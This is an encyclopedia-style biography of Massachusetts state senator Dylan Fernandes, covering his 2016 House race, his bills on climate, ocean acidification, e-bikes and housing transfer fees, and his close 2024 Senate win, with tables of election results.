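# Dylan Fernandes, Massachusetts legislator: career, House record and bills on artificial intelligence

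## Education, campaign work and the 2016 election to the House

Dylan Fernandes is a Democratic politician from Falmouth, a town on Cape Cod in Massachusetts. He has represented the Plymouth and Barnstable district in the state Senate since January 1, 2025. He won a second term in November 2026 against the Republican Kari MacRae, according to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Two Veteran Cape Lawmakers Return To Beacon Hill* (2026). Before entering the Senate, he represented the Barnstable, Dukes and Nantucket district in the state House of Representatives for eight years. His official House biography, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Representative Dylan A. Fernandes*, lists his main concerns as climate change, affordable housing, the opioid epidemic and access to health care. He has also filed two bills on employers' use of artificial intelligence.

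### The district and the legislature

When Fernandes first ran, the House district covered Martha's Vineyard, Nantucket, the Elizabeth Islands and four precincts of Falmouth, including Woods Hole, according to the MV Times, a Martha's Vineyard newspaper. The islands had lost their own seats in a redistricting almost 40 years earlier. Eric Turkington, a Falmouth Democrat, held the combined seat for 20 years, until Timothy Madden of Nantucket won it in 2008 and became the first islander in the legislature since the redistricting. The main dispute in the 2016 race was whether the seat should stay with an islander.

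The Massachusetts legislature, called the General Court, has a House of 160 members and a Senate of 40. Members serve two-year terms, and a legislative session lasts the same two years. Bills start as petitions. For instance, the legislature lists a proposed tax on digital advertising as a petition of "Dylan A. Fernandes and others" that went to the revenue committee. Residents can also petition through a willing legislator, and a town can use a home-rule petition to ask for a law that applies only to that town.

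Each bill goes first to a joint committee, which has members from both chambers and covers one subject. The committee holds a public hearing and then recommends for or against the bill. It can also issue a study order, which nominally sends the bill for further study but usually ends it for that session. A bill with a favorable report commonly goes to a chamber's budget committee, called Ways and Means, and many bills never leave it. Those that leave get a floor vote in one chamber and must then pass the other. If the chambers pass different versions, a conference committee with members from each tries to write a single version. The governor has ten days to sign the bill, veto it or return it with amendments, and a two-thirds vote in each chamber can override a veto.

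Most bills that fail run out of time rather than lose a vote. During Fernandes's House years, formal sessions normally ended on July 31 of the second year of each two-year session, and in the informal sessions that followed, one member's objection could hold up a bill. Any bill that has not passed by the end of the two years lapses, and its sponsor has to refile it and start over. Opposition from the other party is a smaller obstacle. Democrats held 126 of the 160 House seats in 2017, according to Martha's Vineyard Magazine's *New Kid in the House* (2017), so a Democrat's bill competes for attention mainly with other Democrats' bills.

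### College, and work for Warren and Healey

Fernandes began college at American University in Washington, D.C. When the financial crisis wiped out his college fund, he transferred to the College of Charleston in South Carolina, which cost less. He graduated in 2013 with a double major in economics and political science.

While serving in the House, Fernandes earned a mid-career master's degree in public administration from the Harvard Kennedy School in 2022. The Rappaport Foundation, which supports rising public officials in Greater Boston, paid his full tuition. The foundation's *Dylan Fernandes* dates the scholarship to 2022, but in *YOUTH VOTE*, a magazine interview from about 2021, Fernandes told Percelay that he had received it the year before. He also said that courses he had taken in digital government and decision science had shaped some of the bills he filed.

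Fernandes began interning on political campaigns at about 18. As a student he read *The Two-Income Trap*, which Elizabeth Warren co-wrote, and in 2012 he took a semester off to work as an organizer on her campaign for the US Senate. This was his first paid job in politics, and he worked on the South Coast, the mainland area around New Bedford and Fall River. The following year he worked on the congressional campaign of Elizabeth Colbert-Busch, a College of Charleston graduate, as the College of Charleston (2017) reported in a profile of Fernandes, its former student.

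Fernandes took a larger job in 2014 as political director of Maura Healey's campaign for attorney general. Healey has been governor since 2023. To appear on the primary ballot, a Massachusetts Democrat running for statewide office must collect thousands of voters' signatures and win the support of at least 15 percent of the delegates at the party convention. Healey told Martha's Vineyard Magazine that Fernandes built the statewide team of volunteers who gathered the signatures, "without which I would never have gotten on the ballot", and then organized the effort to secure delegates. Healey is a political ally, which makes her praise less reliable, but her account of his duties is specific.

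Healey won, and Fernandes followed her into the Attorney General's Office. *Dylan Fernandes*, an endorsement page by the progressive political group Mass Alliance, gives the most detailed description of his work there. He started in the consumer division, where he mediated disputes between customers and businesses and tried to get people their money back. In the Civil Rights Division, he handled discrimination in housing, employment, shops and schools, and worked on disability rights. He then became digital director for the whole office and ran advocacy campaigns for earned sick time, equal pay, clean energy and transgender rights, the last under the slogan "Everyone Welcome". Some of the page's wording is identical to the candidate biography in *Barnstable Dukes Nantucket* (2016), a guide to the primary by the local news site CapeCod.com, so the text very likely came from his campaign. The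 official House biography also lists the civil rights and digital posts, but not the consumer one.

All of this took less than two years. Healey became attorney general in January 2015, and Fernandes resigned in 2016 to run for office, according to a Vineyard Gazette profile that autumn. He emphasized this period in his campaign.

### The Democratic primary of 2016

Ewell Hopkins, a member of the planning board in the Vineyard town of Oak Bluffs, had already announced a primary challenge to Madden when Madden decided to leave after four terms. Five Democrats and two independents ran for the open seat, but no Republicans did.

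At a summer forum in West Tisbury covered by the Vineyard Gazette, the Democrats disagreed little about policy but were divided by geography. Fernandes wanted more offshore wind turbines. Jessica Lambert of Falmouth, a scientist by training, also put climate change first, and Michael Heylin, another Falmouth candidate, attacked lobbyists. Timothy Soverino, a former Nantucket selectman and firefighter, argued that construction and housing were so different on the islands that "this seat needs to be an Island seat", and asked voters to choose one of the island candidates. Hopkins complained of too much focus on Boston and offered to "bring the conversation home".

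Fernandes took the opposite approach and ran on his connections in Boston. In a written statement before the primary, published in the Vineyard Gazette as *Dylan Fernandes, State Representative*, he called himself the only candidate with state-level experience in politics and public service. This was an overstatement, because Jacob Ferry, one of the two independents, had interned for Madden and then served as chief of staff to a Republican state representative, as the Gazette had reported when Ferry entered the race.

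Fernandes won the Democratic primary on September 8 with 3,385 votes, or 48.4 percent, against 2,454, or 35.1 percent, for Hopkins. Heylin took 7.1 percent, Soverino 5.1 and Lambert 4.2. These percentages exclude 45 write-in votes. The town-by-town count in the Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's *2016 State Representative Democratic Primary* shows that his win depended on Falmouth, where he took more than two-thirds of the vote even with two other Falmouth candidates on the ballot. Outside Falmouth, Hopkins beat him by 626 votes. Hopkins carried all six towns on Martha's Vineyard, and Soverino beat Fernandes on Nantucket, 284 to 272. The only other town where Fernandes came first was Gosnold, which covers the Elizabeth Islands, where he received three votes.

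The table compares the primary with the November election, with town figures totaled by island. The November figures come from the Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's *2016 State Representative General Election*.

| Place | Primary: Fernandes | Primary: Hopkins | Primary: other three | November: Fernandes | November: Glidden | November: Ferry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falmouth (part) | 1,856 | 299 | 577 | 6,357 | 1,099 | 706 |
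| Martha's Vineyard | 1,254 | 2,110 | 244 | 5,090 | 3,995 | 1,637 |
| Nantucket | 272 | 44 | 332 | 1,560 | 4,492 | 201 |
| Gosnold | 3 | 1 | 2 | 23 | 15 | 22 |
| Total | 3,385 | 2,454 | 1,155 | 13,030 | 9,601 | 2,566 |

### The general election

No Republican was on the ballot, and CapeCod.com's report the morning after the primary, *Fernandes Wins Crowded Race For Falmouth, Islands State Rep. Seat*, treated Fernandes as the likely next representative. The general election was closer than the report suggested. One opponent, Tobias Glidden, was a 28-year-old stonemason who had served three years on Nantucket's board of selectmen, the elected body that runs the town. A week after the primary, Ferry quit the race and endorsed Glidden, telling the Vineyard Gazette that the two were "very similar candidates" and would only hurt each other by both staying in. Ferry's name remained on the ballot.

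Glidden pressed the island argument harder than the Democrats had, and joined to it an argument about experience. "You don't cut your teeth being a state representative; you start in local office," he wrote in his statement for the Vineyard Gazette. He pointed to Nantucket's $100 million town budget, which he had helped oversee, and promised to be the islands' voice in Boston and not the reverse. Fernandes replied, in a side-by-side questionnaire in the MV Times, that his working relationships with legislators and their staff were what would get things done for the Vineyard. He added that he was the only candidate with a college education. (Glidden had studied at Concordia University in Montreal and at an architecture institute in San Francisco, but did not mention a degree from either.)

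Both men named housing, opioid addiction and climate change as urgent, and they proposed different remedies:

- **Housing.** Glidden wanted a housing bank, a public fund for affordable homes that would draw on a 0.5 percent fee on property sales above $2 million. Fernandes talked about zoning, and in particular about allowing denser building in town centers. He later filed transfer-fee bills of his own.
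- **Opioids.** Fernandes asked for more money for prevention, longer treatment and tougher rules for insurers. Glidden, who also favored universal health care, wanted limits on television and online advertising for prescription drugs, as he told the Vineyard Gazette.
- **Taxes and schools.** Fernandes supported a carbon tax, and a higher tax on millionaires to help pay for schools. At an education forum in Hyannis, Glidden spoke against the Common Core curriculum standards and teaching to tests.

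Reports conflict on Glidden's position on marijuana legalization, which was on the state ballot that November. Merchant (2016), in *Local Candidates Focus on Education at Hyannis Forum*, wrote that all the candidates there opposed it. But Glidden told Duncan, in *NOT SO FAST*, an interview published just before the vote, that he supported it because prohibition had failed. Either the forum report included him by mistake or he changed his mind in the last weeks before the vote.

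Just before the election, a story spread that Fernandes wanted the Steamship Authority, the public body that runs passenger and freight ferries to the islands, to move its freight operations to New Bedford. He denied this after the election in the Vineyard Gazette's *Raring to Go, Freshman Legislators Are a Team*, saying he had only welcomed a study of whether such a move was viable. In the same interview, he said his campaign had knocked on more than 8,000 doors across the district and spent over $2,000 on ferry tickets. He had campaigned alongside Julian Cyr, a Democrat from Truro who won the overlapping state Senate seat on the same day.

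On November 8 Fernandes took 51.7 percent of the vote, Glidden 38.1 and Ferry 10.2. Fernandes again relied on Falmouth, which cast about a third of the ballots and gave him nearly half of his votes. Glidden won Nantucket by almost three to one and led in the district outside Falmouth by 1,829 votes. The difference from September was Martha's Vineyard, where Fernandes had lost every town in the primary and now carried all six towns except Edgartown. Ferry had withdrawn too late to be removed from the ballot, but Fernandes would still have won by 863 votes if all 2,566 of Ferry's votes had gone to Glidden.

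### Three uncontested re-elections

Fernandes took his seat on January 4, 2017, ten days after his 27th birthday. His campaign describes him as the second-youngest member of the House in that session. In February, offensive Facebook posts resurfaced, some nearly a decade old, including remarks that disparaged Native Americans. Fernandes, whose district includes the Aquinnah Wampanoag community, apologized in a statement to the Cape Cod Times and described the posts as teenage conversations with friends "in jest".

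The Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's *Dylan A. Fernandes (D)* lists him as the only candidate in the Democratic primary and the general election in 2018, 2020 and 2022. In the 2022 general election he received 15,858 votes, with 227 write-ins for other people, according to Ballotpedia's *Dylan Fernandes*. He therefore had to beat opponents for a House seat only in the two contests of 2016, and the size of his later victories does not measure his popularity. At the end of his first year he told Martha's Vineyard Magazine that he would like to serve three or four more terms. He served three more, and gave up the seat in 2024 to run for the state Senate.

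## Committees and laws in the House, 2017 to 2024

Fernandes worked mostly on climate, energy and housing in the House, and his social media posts had a similar emphasis. In a University of Pittsburgh archive of 6,444 of his posts from 2020 to 2024, the share about the environment is 12.1 percentage points above the median for legislators of his party, and the share about housing is 7.3 points above. Several of his proposals became law as part of larger bills, but his best-known bill, on the Paris Agreement, did not.

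### Committee posts

From his second term on, Fernandes held these posts:

| Session | Vice chair | Other committees |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | None | Telecommunications, Utilities and Energy; Global Warming and Climate Change; Post Audit and Oversight; Redistricting |
| 2021–2022 | Tourism, Arts and Cultural Development | Ways and Means; Telecommunications, Utilities and Energy; Global Warming and Climate Change |
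| 2023–2024 | Environment and Natural Resources | Ways and Means; Telecommunications, Utilities and Energy; Global Warming and Climate Change |

The MV Times took the first set from a press release by Fernandes's office. Fitzpatrick reported the second in *Fernandes Named Tourism Committee Vice Chair* for CapeCod.com, and Fernandes's campaign lists the third.

The energy committee received Fernandes's offshore wind bills in 2021 and 2023. The environment committee hears bills on water pollution, pesticides and plastics, and he had filed bills on all of these before he became its vice chair. The tourism post gave him influence over one of the main industries of the Cape and islands. Ways and Means was probably his most useful seat because many bills wait there, although its chair controls them far more than an ordinary member does. Post Audit and Oversight investigates state agencies. The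 Redistricting committee redraws district lines after each census, and the next redrawing was not due until 2021. None of these committees handled labor law, the subject of his 2023 bill on workplace surveillance.

### The Paris Agreement bill

Fernandes told the Rappaport Foundation that he expected about two and a half feet of sea level rise this century, and that large parts of his district would disappear. On January 20, 2017, the day Donald Trump became president, Fernandes filed a bill to tie Massachusetts to the Paris Agreement, the 2015 pact under which countries set targets for greenhouse gas emissions. He later said he had expected Trump to withdraw the United States from the pact. Trump announced the withdrawal that summer.

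A state cannot join the Paris Climate Agreement, so Fernandes's bill made Massachusetts a "non-party stakeholder", a term that covers cities, companies and other bodies that support the agreement's aims. His original text, *An Act relative to Massachusetts participation in the Paris Climate Agreement* (2017), gave the state's Department of Environmental Protection several duties. The House Ways and Means committee weakened most of them in the draft it sent to the floor.

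| Subject | Fernandes's text, January 2017 | Ways and Means draft, November 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on emissions and climate damage | The department "shall" adopt them, as appropriate | The department "may" adopt them |
| Paris guidelines | State efforts must meet or exceed them | State efforts may support them |
| Reporting | Required entries in a UN online register, and a state progress report every two years | Optional entries in the register, and no separate report |
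| UN standards, when writing climate regulations | The department "shall strive to meet or exceed" them | The same |

The committee's draft kept only one firm duty, to "strive", and neither text set an emissions limit of its own. The House adopted three floor amendments and then passed the bill on November 1, after Fernandes's first floor speech. The Massachusetts Legislature records the vote as 146 to 10, though some early reports gave 145 votes in favor.

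New England Public Media's *Mass. House Votes To Commit State To Goals Of Paris Climate Accord* (2017) reported that 23 of the 34 House Republicans voted in favor. One of the ten opponents, Joseph McKenna of Webster, objected to a state legislature "engaging in foreign policy", according to the Greenfield Recorder's *The House and Senate* (2017). He added that Massachusetts could meet the same standards without the agreement.

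Senator Michael Barrett, a Democrat who co-chaired the energy committee, made a more damaging criticism when he said the bill amounted to "running in place". Massachusetts's share of the US goal for 2025 under the Paris agreement was almost identical to the target state law already set for 2020, so meeting it would require almost no further cuts in those five years. Fernandes agreed that the state should also adopt carbon pricing and tougher goals. He defended the bill as a message to the country and a commitment to open international reporting, but the committee's draft had made that reporting optional.

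Fernandes told the MV Times that he expected the Senate to pass the Paris bill and Governor Charlie Baker, a Republican, to sign it. In February 2018, a Senate committee instead merged it with four other bills into a new draft of Senator Marc Pacheco's climate bill, *An Act relative to 2030 and 2040 emissions benchmarks* (2017). The Senate replaced that draft with another in June. The Paris bill never became law, and LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *MA H3994* (2017), lists it as "died in chamber". Fernandes's campaign site accurately describes it as the first bill he "passed through the House".

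### Ocean acidification

Another of his 2017 proposals, on ocean acidification, did become law. Seawater that absorbs carbon dioxide becomes more acidic and holds less of the mineral that oysters, clams and scallops need for their shells. Nitrogen from septic tanks and fertilizer makes this worse near shore because it feeds algae that acidify the water when they die. Cape Cod growers harvested $12.7 million worth of oysters and quahogs (hard clams) in 2015.

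Fernandes and Senator Julian Cyr, whose district overlapped his, both filed proposals for a special commission to study ocean acidification. Fernandes lobbied colleagues with the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution and found 24 cosponsors, the MV Times reported. Cyr added the proposal's text to a bill on environmental borrowing in June 2018, according to his office's article *Commission On studying Ocean Acidification is now Law*. Governor Charlie Baker signed the bill into law that August.

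The commission was due to report in late 2019 but needed more time. In March 2020 Fernandes filed a *Resolve creating a technical fix to the Ocean Acidification Commission* (2020) to revive and continue it. The commission's report came out in February 2021 and projected that ocean acidity could rise by 114 percent by 2100. It estimated that the US shellfish industry could be losing more than $400 million a year by then. The MV Times reported that the commission recommended cutting carbon emissions and nitrogen pollution. Cyr called for better monitoring and a permanent council and trust to continue the work.

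The study had wide support, including from the Massachusetts Farm Bureau Federation. Acting on it has been slower because sewers, septic systems and monitoring all cost money. In 2021, Fernandes filed bills on nutrient pollution and on incentives for towns to reduce it. He and Cyr filed two more in 2023, and the New England Aquarium's *Ocean Acidification* (2023) promoted them as the next step.

### Electric bicycles

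Massachusetts law did not define electric bicycles (e-bikes), so they fell into the same category as gas-powered mopeds. This also left towns unsure what rules they could set for bike paths. Fernandes filed a bill in the 2019–2020 session to define e-bikes, but it became part of a wider dispute over scooters and similar devices. He tried again in 2021 with Steven Owens, a Democrat from Watertown.

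Before their bill passed, Agency Checklists (2022), an insurance news site, described its three classes of electric bikes. A Class 1 motor helps only while the rider pedals and cuts out at 20 miles per hour. A Class 2 motor can move the bike without pedaling, up to the same speed. Class 3 covers faster bikes that still require pedaling.

The legislature put definitions of the first two classes of e-bike into a transportation borrowing bill, which Governor Baker signed in August 2022. It left out Class 3 as a compromise between the chambers. The cycling group MassBike, in *E-Bike Definitions and E-Bike Rebates Signed Into Law by Governor Baker*, credits Fernandes, Owens and Senator Sal DiDomenico with the definitions, and Representative Natalie Blais with the $1 million for rebates in the same law.

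Speed remains the main objection to these vehicles. James Arciero, the House chair of the transportation committee, complained to News From The States about riders passing families at 25 miles per hour, and backed a later proposal to regulate devices by speed rather than type. Advocates of the earlier bill had argued that a legal definition would help, because towns could then set speed limits or ban e-bikes from particular paths.

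### Offshore wind

Fernandes has supported offshore wind since his first campaign, and the waters south of his old district are among the best sites for it in the country. His 2021 bill with Cyr would have authorized the state to seek more wind power contracts. According to ELM Action's *Cement our leadership as a hub for offshore wind*, it also required developers to:

- avoid, minimize and mitigate environmental damage;
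- pay for continued monitoring;
- submit plans for including minority workers and businesses.

A different wind bill, from House leadership, became law. It had similar aims, including protection for fishing and the coast. Fernandes was one of many cosponsors listed in FastDemocracy's *An Act advancing offshore wind and clean energy* (2022), and he spoke for the bill on the floor. The House passed it in March 2022, and The New Bedford Light reported that all but one Democrat and more than half of the Republicans voted for it. The House and Senate negotiated a final version, which Baker signed on August 11 despite "deep misgivings" about parts of it, as Young (2022) reported in *Baker Signs Bill To Accelerate Clean Energy Push*.

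Fernandes's supporters also credit him with the law's terms on project labor agreements, which are contracts with unions that set pay and conditions before construction starts. He campaigned for labor and environmental terms, but the law had many sponsors and its final text was negotiated, so it is hard to say how much of it is his. In 2023 he filed another wind bill, *An Act strengthening Massachusetts as the national leader in offshore wind*.

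### Housing and the transfer fee

In late 2023, Fernandes told the Rappaport Foundation that the median home price was around $4.5 million on Nantucket and between $1 million and $2 million on Martha's Vineyard. Many year-round workers there could not afford to buy a home, or had already left. His main proposal was a transfer fee, a charge on expensive property sales that a town would spend on housing.

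In 2017, Fernandes filed a bill to let Nantucket charge a fee on real estate sales. In 2021, he and Elizabeth Malia of Boston proposed letting any city or town charge up to 2 percent. Governor Maura Healey included a similar fee in her 2023 housing bill, at 0.5 to 2 percent of the part of the price above $1 million, or above the county's median price if that was higher. With a $1 million threshold and a 2 percent rate, a $3 million sale would bring in $40,000. Fernandes has said he was the first legislator to propose such a "mansion tax", though Nantucket's town meeting had asked for the fee before he filed the bill.

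In June 2024 the House left the fee out of its version of Healey's bill. CAI's *Local-option real estate fee, championed by Nantucket, left out of House bill* (2024) reports the arguments on both sides. House Speaker Ron Mariano said he did not want a tax "just to help rich communities", because only expensive towns would raise much from it. The Massachusetts Association of Realtors argued that the fee would raise the cost of buying a home and discourage construction. Tucker Holland, Nantucket's former housing director, replied that the island's year-round residents were not the rich people Mariano had in mind.

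Fernandes and Sarah Peake of Provincetown proposed a narrower transfer fee, on sales above $2 million and only in Barnstable, Dukes and Nantucket counties. This would have exempted Greater Boston, whose real estate board led the lobbying. But it did not address Mariano's objection, since it limited the fee to some of the most expensive places in the state. The final law, the Affordable Homes Act of August 2024, has no transfer fee.

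His separate bill for Martha's Vineyard, *An Act establishing the Martha's Vineyard housing bank* (2023), went a little further, proposing a 2 percent fee on sales over $1 million to pay for year-round affordable homes. Elected members from the island's six towns, plus one at large, would run the bank. The House gave the bill initial approval on August 29, 2024, which an island housing planner called "a positive sign" in the MV Times (2024). Banker & Tradesman reported that fewer than ten representatives attended. Because the session was informal, the approval shows that nobody present objected, but it is weak evidence of support in the full House. The bill died on December 31.

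The fee was still not law in August 2026, when the Vineyard Gazette (2026) reported another failed session. The median Vineyard home had sold for $1.6 million in 2025, so a fee with a $1 million threshold would apply to most sales. Supporters got a better answer to the realtors in May 2026, when a UMass Donahue Institute study of a similar fee in the Hamptons suggested that the Vineyard could raise $10 million a year without meaningfully reducing sales.

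Fernandes had more success with help for seasonal communities, which are towns whose population and housing demand rise sharply in summer. He and Peake proposed an amendment to the 2024 housing bill, *Amendment #240 to H4707*, that defined the term and counted households earning up to 150 percent of the area's median income as low or moderate income. The final law created a seasonal designation, and every town on the two islands received it automatically. According to CAI, these towns can set up a year-round housing trust without a home-rule petition, buy restrictions that keep a home in year-round use, and develop housing for public employees. They can also give residents larger property tax exemptions. The state had offered the designation to 43 communities by December 2025, according to its *Seasonal Community Designation Overview*. The law gives towns new ways to spend housing money,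 but it does not provide the new funding source Fernandes wanted.

### Opioids and access to care

Fernandes told Percelay that the Cape and islands had some of the state's highest rates of opioid overdose deaths, and that he had lost people he knew to the epidemic. In 2017 he proposed a commission to study treatment options. Bills he filed in 2019 with Tami Gouveia and in 2021 with Marjorie Decker would have allowed a trial of supervised consumption sites, where people use drugs they bring with them and staff intervene if someone overdoses.

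Opponents pointed out that federal law bans premises for illegal drug use, and the US attorney in Boston had threatened to prosecute. Supporters answered that such sites keep people alive long enough to enter treatment. Neither bill passed. On his campaign website, Fernandes still supports harm reduction, meaning measures that make drug use less deadly, and says drug companies' settlement money should go to people with addictions.

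Fernandes did less on access to care in general. In 2021 he cosponsored a bill to make insurers pay for treatment of certain disorders of the face and skull. He has also praised the ROE Act, the 2020 law that protects abortion rights in Massachusetts, but described it as an achievement of the whole legislature. His campaign says he brought reproductive health services to Cape Cod but does not name a law.

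### The migrant flights of September 2022

On September 14, 2022, two chartered planes landed on Martha's Vineyard with about 50 migrants, most from Venezuela. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had arranged the flights from Texas, and islanders had no warning. They housed the migrants in an Edgartown church for two nights, until the state moved the group to a military base on Cape Cod.

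Fernandes acted mainly as a spokesman for the island, while local volunteers and state agencies did most of the practical work. He described the relief effort on Twitter, accused DeSantis of using families for political gain and called for a federal investigation. DeSantis's office argued that states with welcoming policies were better placed to care for migrants. The following week, The Boston Globe profiled Fernandes as a 32-year-old legislator suddenly receiving national attention.

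According to Dylan Fernandes's campaign, the House unanimously adopted his amendment in March 2024 to give veterans priority for places in the state's emergency shelters, which arriving migrant families had helped fill.

### How many laws?

His campaign biography, written while he was a representative, says that 30 of his bills became law. The newer home page, *Dylan Fernandes for MA State Senate*, says 40. That page calls him a state senator, so its count very likely includes laws from 2025 and 2026 and is not a reliable figure for his House years.

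Even the figure of 30 depends on a broad definition of "his bills", many of which were home-rule petitions. Of the 21 bills under his name on the Massachusetts Legislature's list for 2017–2018, 11 had been approved by a town vote. For 2021–2022, the figure was 12 out of 48. One renamed Chilmark's board of selectmen the select board, and another let Tisbury keep some firefighters past the retirement age. Petitions like these usually meet little opposition because they affect only the town that asked for them, though the transfer fee was an exception.

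Shared credit also makes it harder to count Fernandes's laws. In 2022 he filed a bill to let Dukes County appoint a treasurer who lived outside the county. A Senate bill for the same purpose became law in February 2024, and LegiPlex's *Dylan Fernandes 2023-2024 Regular Session* lists him as a cosponsor. He also proposed the acidification commission and the e-bike definitions, which became law as parts of larger bills.

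Fernandes wrote in the MV Times that he had passed 11 bills through the House in his first session, but not all of them became law. The Paris bill, for example, died in the Senate. Thirty laws in eight years is plausible if the count includes local acts and parts of larger bills. It would be misleading as a count of statewide laws he wrote, since none of the major statewide proposals described above became a separate law under his name.

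## The 2024 state Senate race and the years since

In late 2023, Fernandes announced that he would run for the state Senate instead of a fifth House term. Susan Moran, a Falmouth Democrat, was giving up the Plymouth and Barnstable seat to run for clerk of the Barnstable County Superior Court, a post she won unopposed.

### A larger and more divided district

The Senate district has eight towns. Falmouth, Bourne, Sandwich and Mashpee make up the Upper Cape, the part of Cape Cod nearest the mainland. Plymouth, Kingston, Pembroke and Plympton are in Plymouth County, on the other side of the Cape Cod Canal. Martha's Vineyard, Nantucket and the Elizabeth Islands vote in Julian Cyr's district, so Fernandes would no longer represent the islands that had been the subject of much of his House work.

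Falmouth, the only town in both Fernandes's old House district and his new Senate district, cast 18 percent of the ballots in the 2024 Senate race. The rest came from towns he had never represented, including Plymouth, which cast a third of the total. An average state senator represents about 176,000 people, four times as many as an average representative.

The new district was also much less safe for a Democrat. No Republican ever opposed Fernandes in a House election, but a Republican, Vinny deMacedo, had held this Senate seat from 2015 until he resigned in late 2019 for a job in higher education. According to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts State Senate Plymouth and Barnstable District*, deMacedo won 58.8 percent of the vote in 2018. Moran won the seat for the Democrats in a May 2020 special election with 56.2 percent, then took 56.3 percent in both of her regular elections, the second against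 Kari MacRae in 2022.

Fernandes did not run for Congress in 2024. U.S. Representative Bill Keating, a Democrat whose 9th district includes the Cape and islands, had no opponent in that year's Democratic primary. He received 99.6 percent of the vote, and the rest went to write-ins, according to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts' 9th Congressional District election, 2024*. Craig Swallow, who ran in 2026, was Keating's first primary challenger in eight years, according to CAI's *Political newcomer challenging Rep. Keating in Democratic primary*.

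### The primaries

Fernandes ran unopposed in the Democratic primary on September 3, 2024, and received 19,831 votes. In the Republican primary, MacRae, a member of the Bourne School Committee, ran against Mathew Muratore, a state representative from Plymouth. The Plymouth Independent, a local news site, reported that week that Muratore led by 50 votes in the unofficial count. The state ordered a recount, which took place in Plymouth on September 11, and Muratore's official margin was 39 votes, 7,005 to 6,966.

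Republican primary voters split along the canal almost as clearly as the whole electorate would in November. MacRae won all four Upper Cape towns and Pembroke. Muratore won the nomination because of Plymouth, where he beat her by 1,293 votes, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *2024 State Senate Republican Primary*.

### The case each side made

Muratore promised more fiscal responsibility and a stronger stance on immigration at a time when many migrants were arriving in Massachusetts, as CapeCod.com reported in *State Rep Mathew Muratore Talks Campaign for State Senator*. Fernandes was more open to attack on immigration than most Democrats because he had become nationally known for defending the migrants flown to Martha's Vineyard in 2022. He could partly answer such attacks by pointing to his shelter amendment for veterans.

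Fernandes campaigned on his record of passing bills and presented himself as the pro-choice candidate. He wanted to make abortion services easier to get on the Cape and islands, although the islands were not in the district he was seeking. His campaign said on BallotReady, a voter-guide site, that he had supported the ROE Act and that his Republican opponent had voted against it. The campaign evidently meant Muratore, since MacRae was not in the legislature when it passed the abortion law in 2020.

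Fernandes still described housing as his constituents' greatest concern. He also had a transportation proposal that suited the new district better than the old one. In an interview with the Rappaport Foundation as he began his campaign, he called for commuter trains between Boston and Cape Cod to relieve traffic at the canal and reduce emissions. He said trains could already run from Buzzards Bay, a village in Bourne on the mainland side, but the tracks on the Cape side needed upgrading. He had filed a bill to start with the Buzzards Bay service. He argued partly on grounds of fairness, because residents had paid for years toward the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority, Greater Boston's public transit agency, without getting a train.

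The three candidates, including MacRae, raised a total of $732,108, more than twice the amount raised in the 2022 race. Governor Maura Healey, whose 2014 campaign Fernandes had worked on, campaigned for him. Boston Globe columnist David Scharfenberg endorsed him. The Plymouth Independent's *Election roundup* called the endorsement unusual because the Globe rarely takes sides in state legislative races. Fernandes said that hundreds of volunteers had knocked on more than 30,000 doors.

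Democrats held 36 of the state Senate's 40 seats in early 2024 and would have kept a very large majority whoever won, so the interest in this race was not about control of the chamber.

### A win by 2,802 votes

Fernandes won on November 5 with 59,137 votes to Muratore's 56,335, or 51 percent to 49. The town results below come from the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *2024 State Senate General Election*.

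| Town | Fernandes | Muratore | Winner's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falmouth | 13,794 | 7,298 | Fernandes, 6,496 |
| Mashpee | 5,655 | 4,236 | Fernandes, 1,419 |
| Sandwich | 6,767 | 6,136 | Fernandes, 631 |
| Bourne | 5,980 | 5,490 | Fernandes, 490 |
| **Upper Cape** | **32,196** | **23,160** | **Fernandes, 9,036** |
| Plymouth | 17,586 | 21,542 | Muratore, 3,956 |
| Pembroke | 4,890 | 5,979 | Muratore, 1,089 |
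| Kingston | 3,709 | 4,543 | Muratore, 834 |
| Plympton | 756 | 1,111 | Muratore, 355 |
| **Plymouth County towns** | **26,941** | **33,175** | **Muratore, 6,234** |

Each candidate won every town on his own side of the canal. Muratore had expected this split on election night, when he told a reporter that for many people the race was about "what side of the bridge you live on", according to CAI's *Fernandes wins state Senate seat in nail-biter* (2024). At 10:15 p.m., only a few hundred votes separated the candidates, with several towns still to report. Muratore called to concede at about 11:30.

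Fernandes owed his win to Falmouth, as he had in both of his 2016 contests. He took nearly two-thirds of the vote there and trailed Muratore by 3,694 votes in the other seven towns combined. Another 6,412 voters left this race blank, more than twice his margin.

His share was about five points below Moran's in 2022, probably in part because Muratore was a sitting legislator from Plymouth, the district's largest town. Other results there that day support this. Kamala Harris won the town with 21,121 votes to Donald Trump's 17,559, so Fernandes ran about 3,500 votes behind Harris, while Muratore ran nearly 4,000 ahead of Trump. A Democrat, Michelle Badger, also won Muratore's old House seat, which covers most of Plymouth and had been held by Republicans since the 1998 election. But Muratore's popularity cannot explain everything, because Plymouth also narrowly preferred the Republican John Deaton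 to Elizabeth Warren for the US Senate.

Fernandes acknowledged the day after the election that he had work to do in Plymouth. He told the Plymouth Independent that listening to its residents would be among his main priorities, and that he hoped to hold a listening tour in December or January. Voters had spoken to him most often about the cost of housing, health care and child care, and about public education and the environment. He also concluded from Trump's victory that state legislatures would have to do more to protect people's rights, and that Democrats needed to do better at reaching working people and those struggling to get by.

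### His successor in the House

Thomas Moakley, a Falmouth Democrat and former assistant district attorney, succeeded Fernandes in the House. Moakley had finished third in the five-way Democratic primary for state Senate that Moran won in March 2020.

A Democratic primary that divided Falmouth and the Vineyard again decided the House seat. Moakley beat Arielle Faria of Martha's Vineyard by 3,499 votes to 2,699 in the preliminary count, according to Graziadei's *Moakley Claims Victory Over Faria In Primary For Democratic State Rep Seat*. Faria came first on the Vineyard, as Ewell Hopkins had against Fernandes in 2016, and Moakley built his lead in Falmouth. Moakley also won Nantucket, 476 to 315, which Fernandes had narrowly lost in his first primary. No one opposed Moakley in November.

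### Work in the Senate

Fernandes first became a committee chair in the Senate, where he has led the Agriculture and Fisheries committee during the 2025–2026 session. The Senate has only 40 members and dozens of committees, and even first-term Democrats often chair one, so the post is a weak sign of seniority. It does give him more control over which bills move. The committee's subject also follows from his earlier work on shellfish and ocean acidification.

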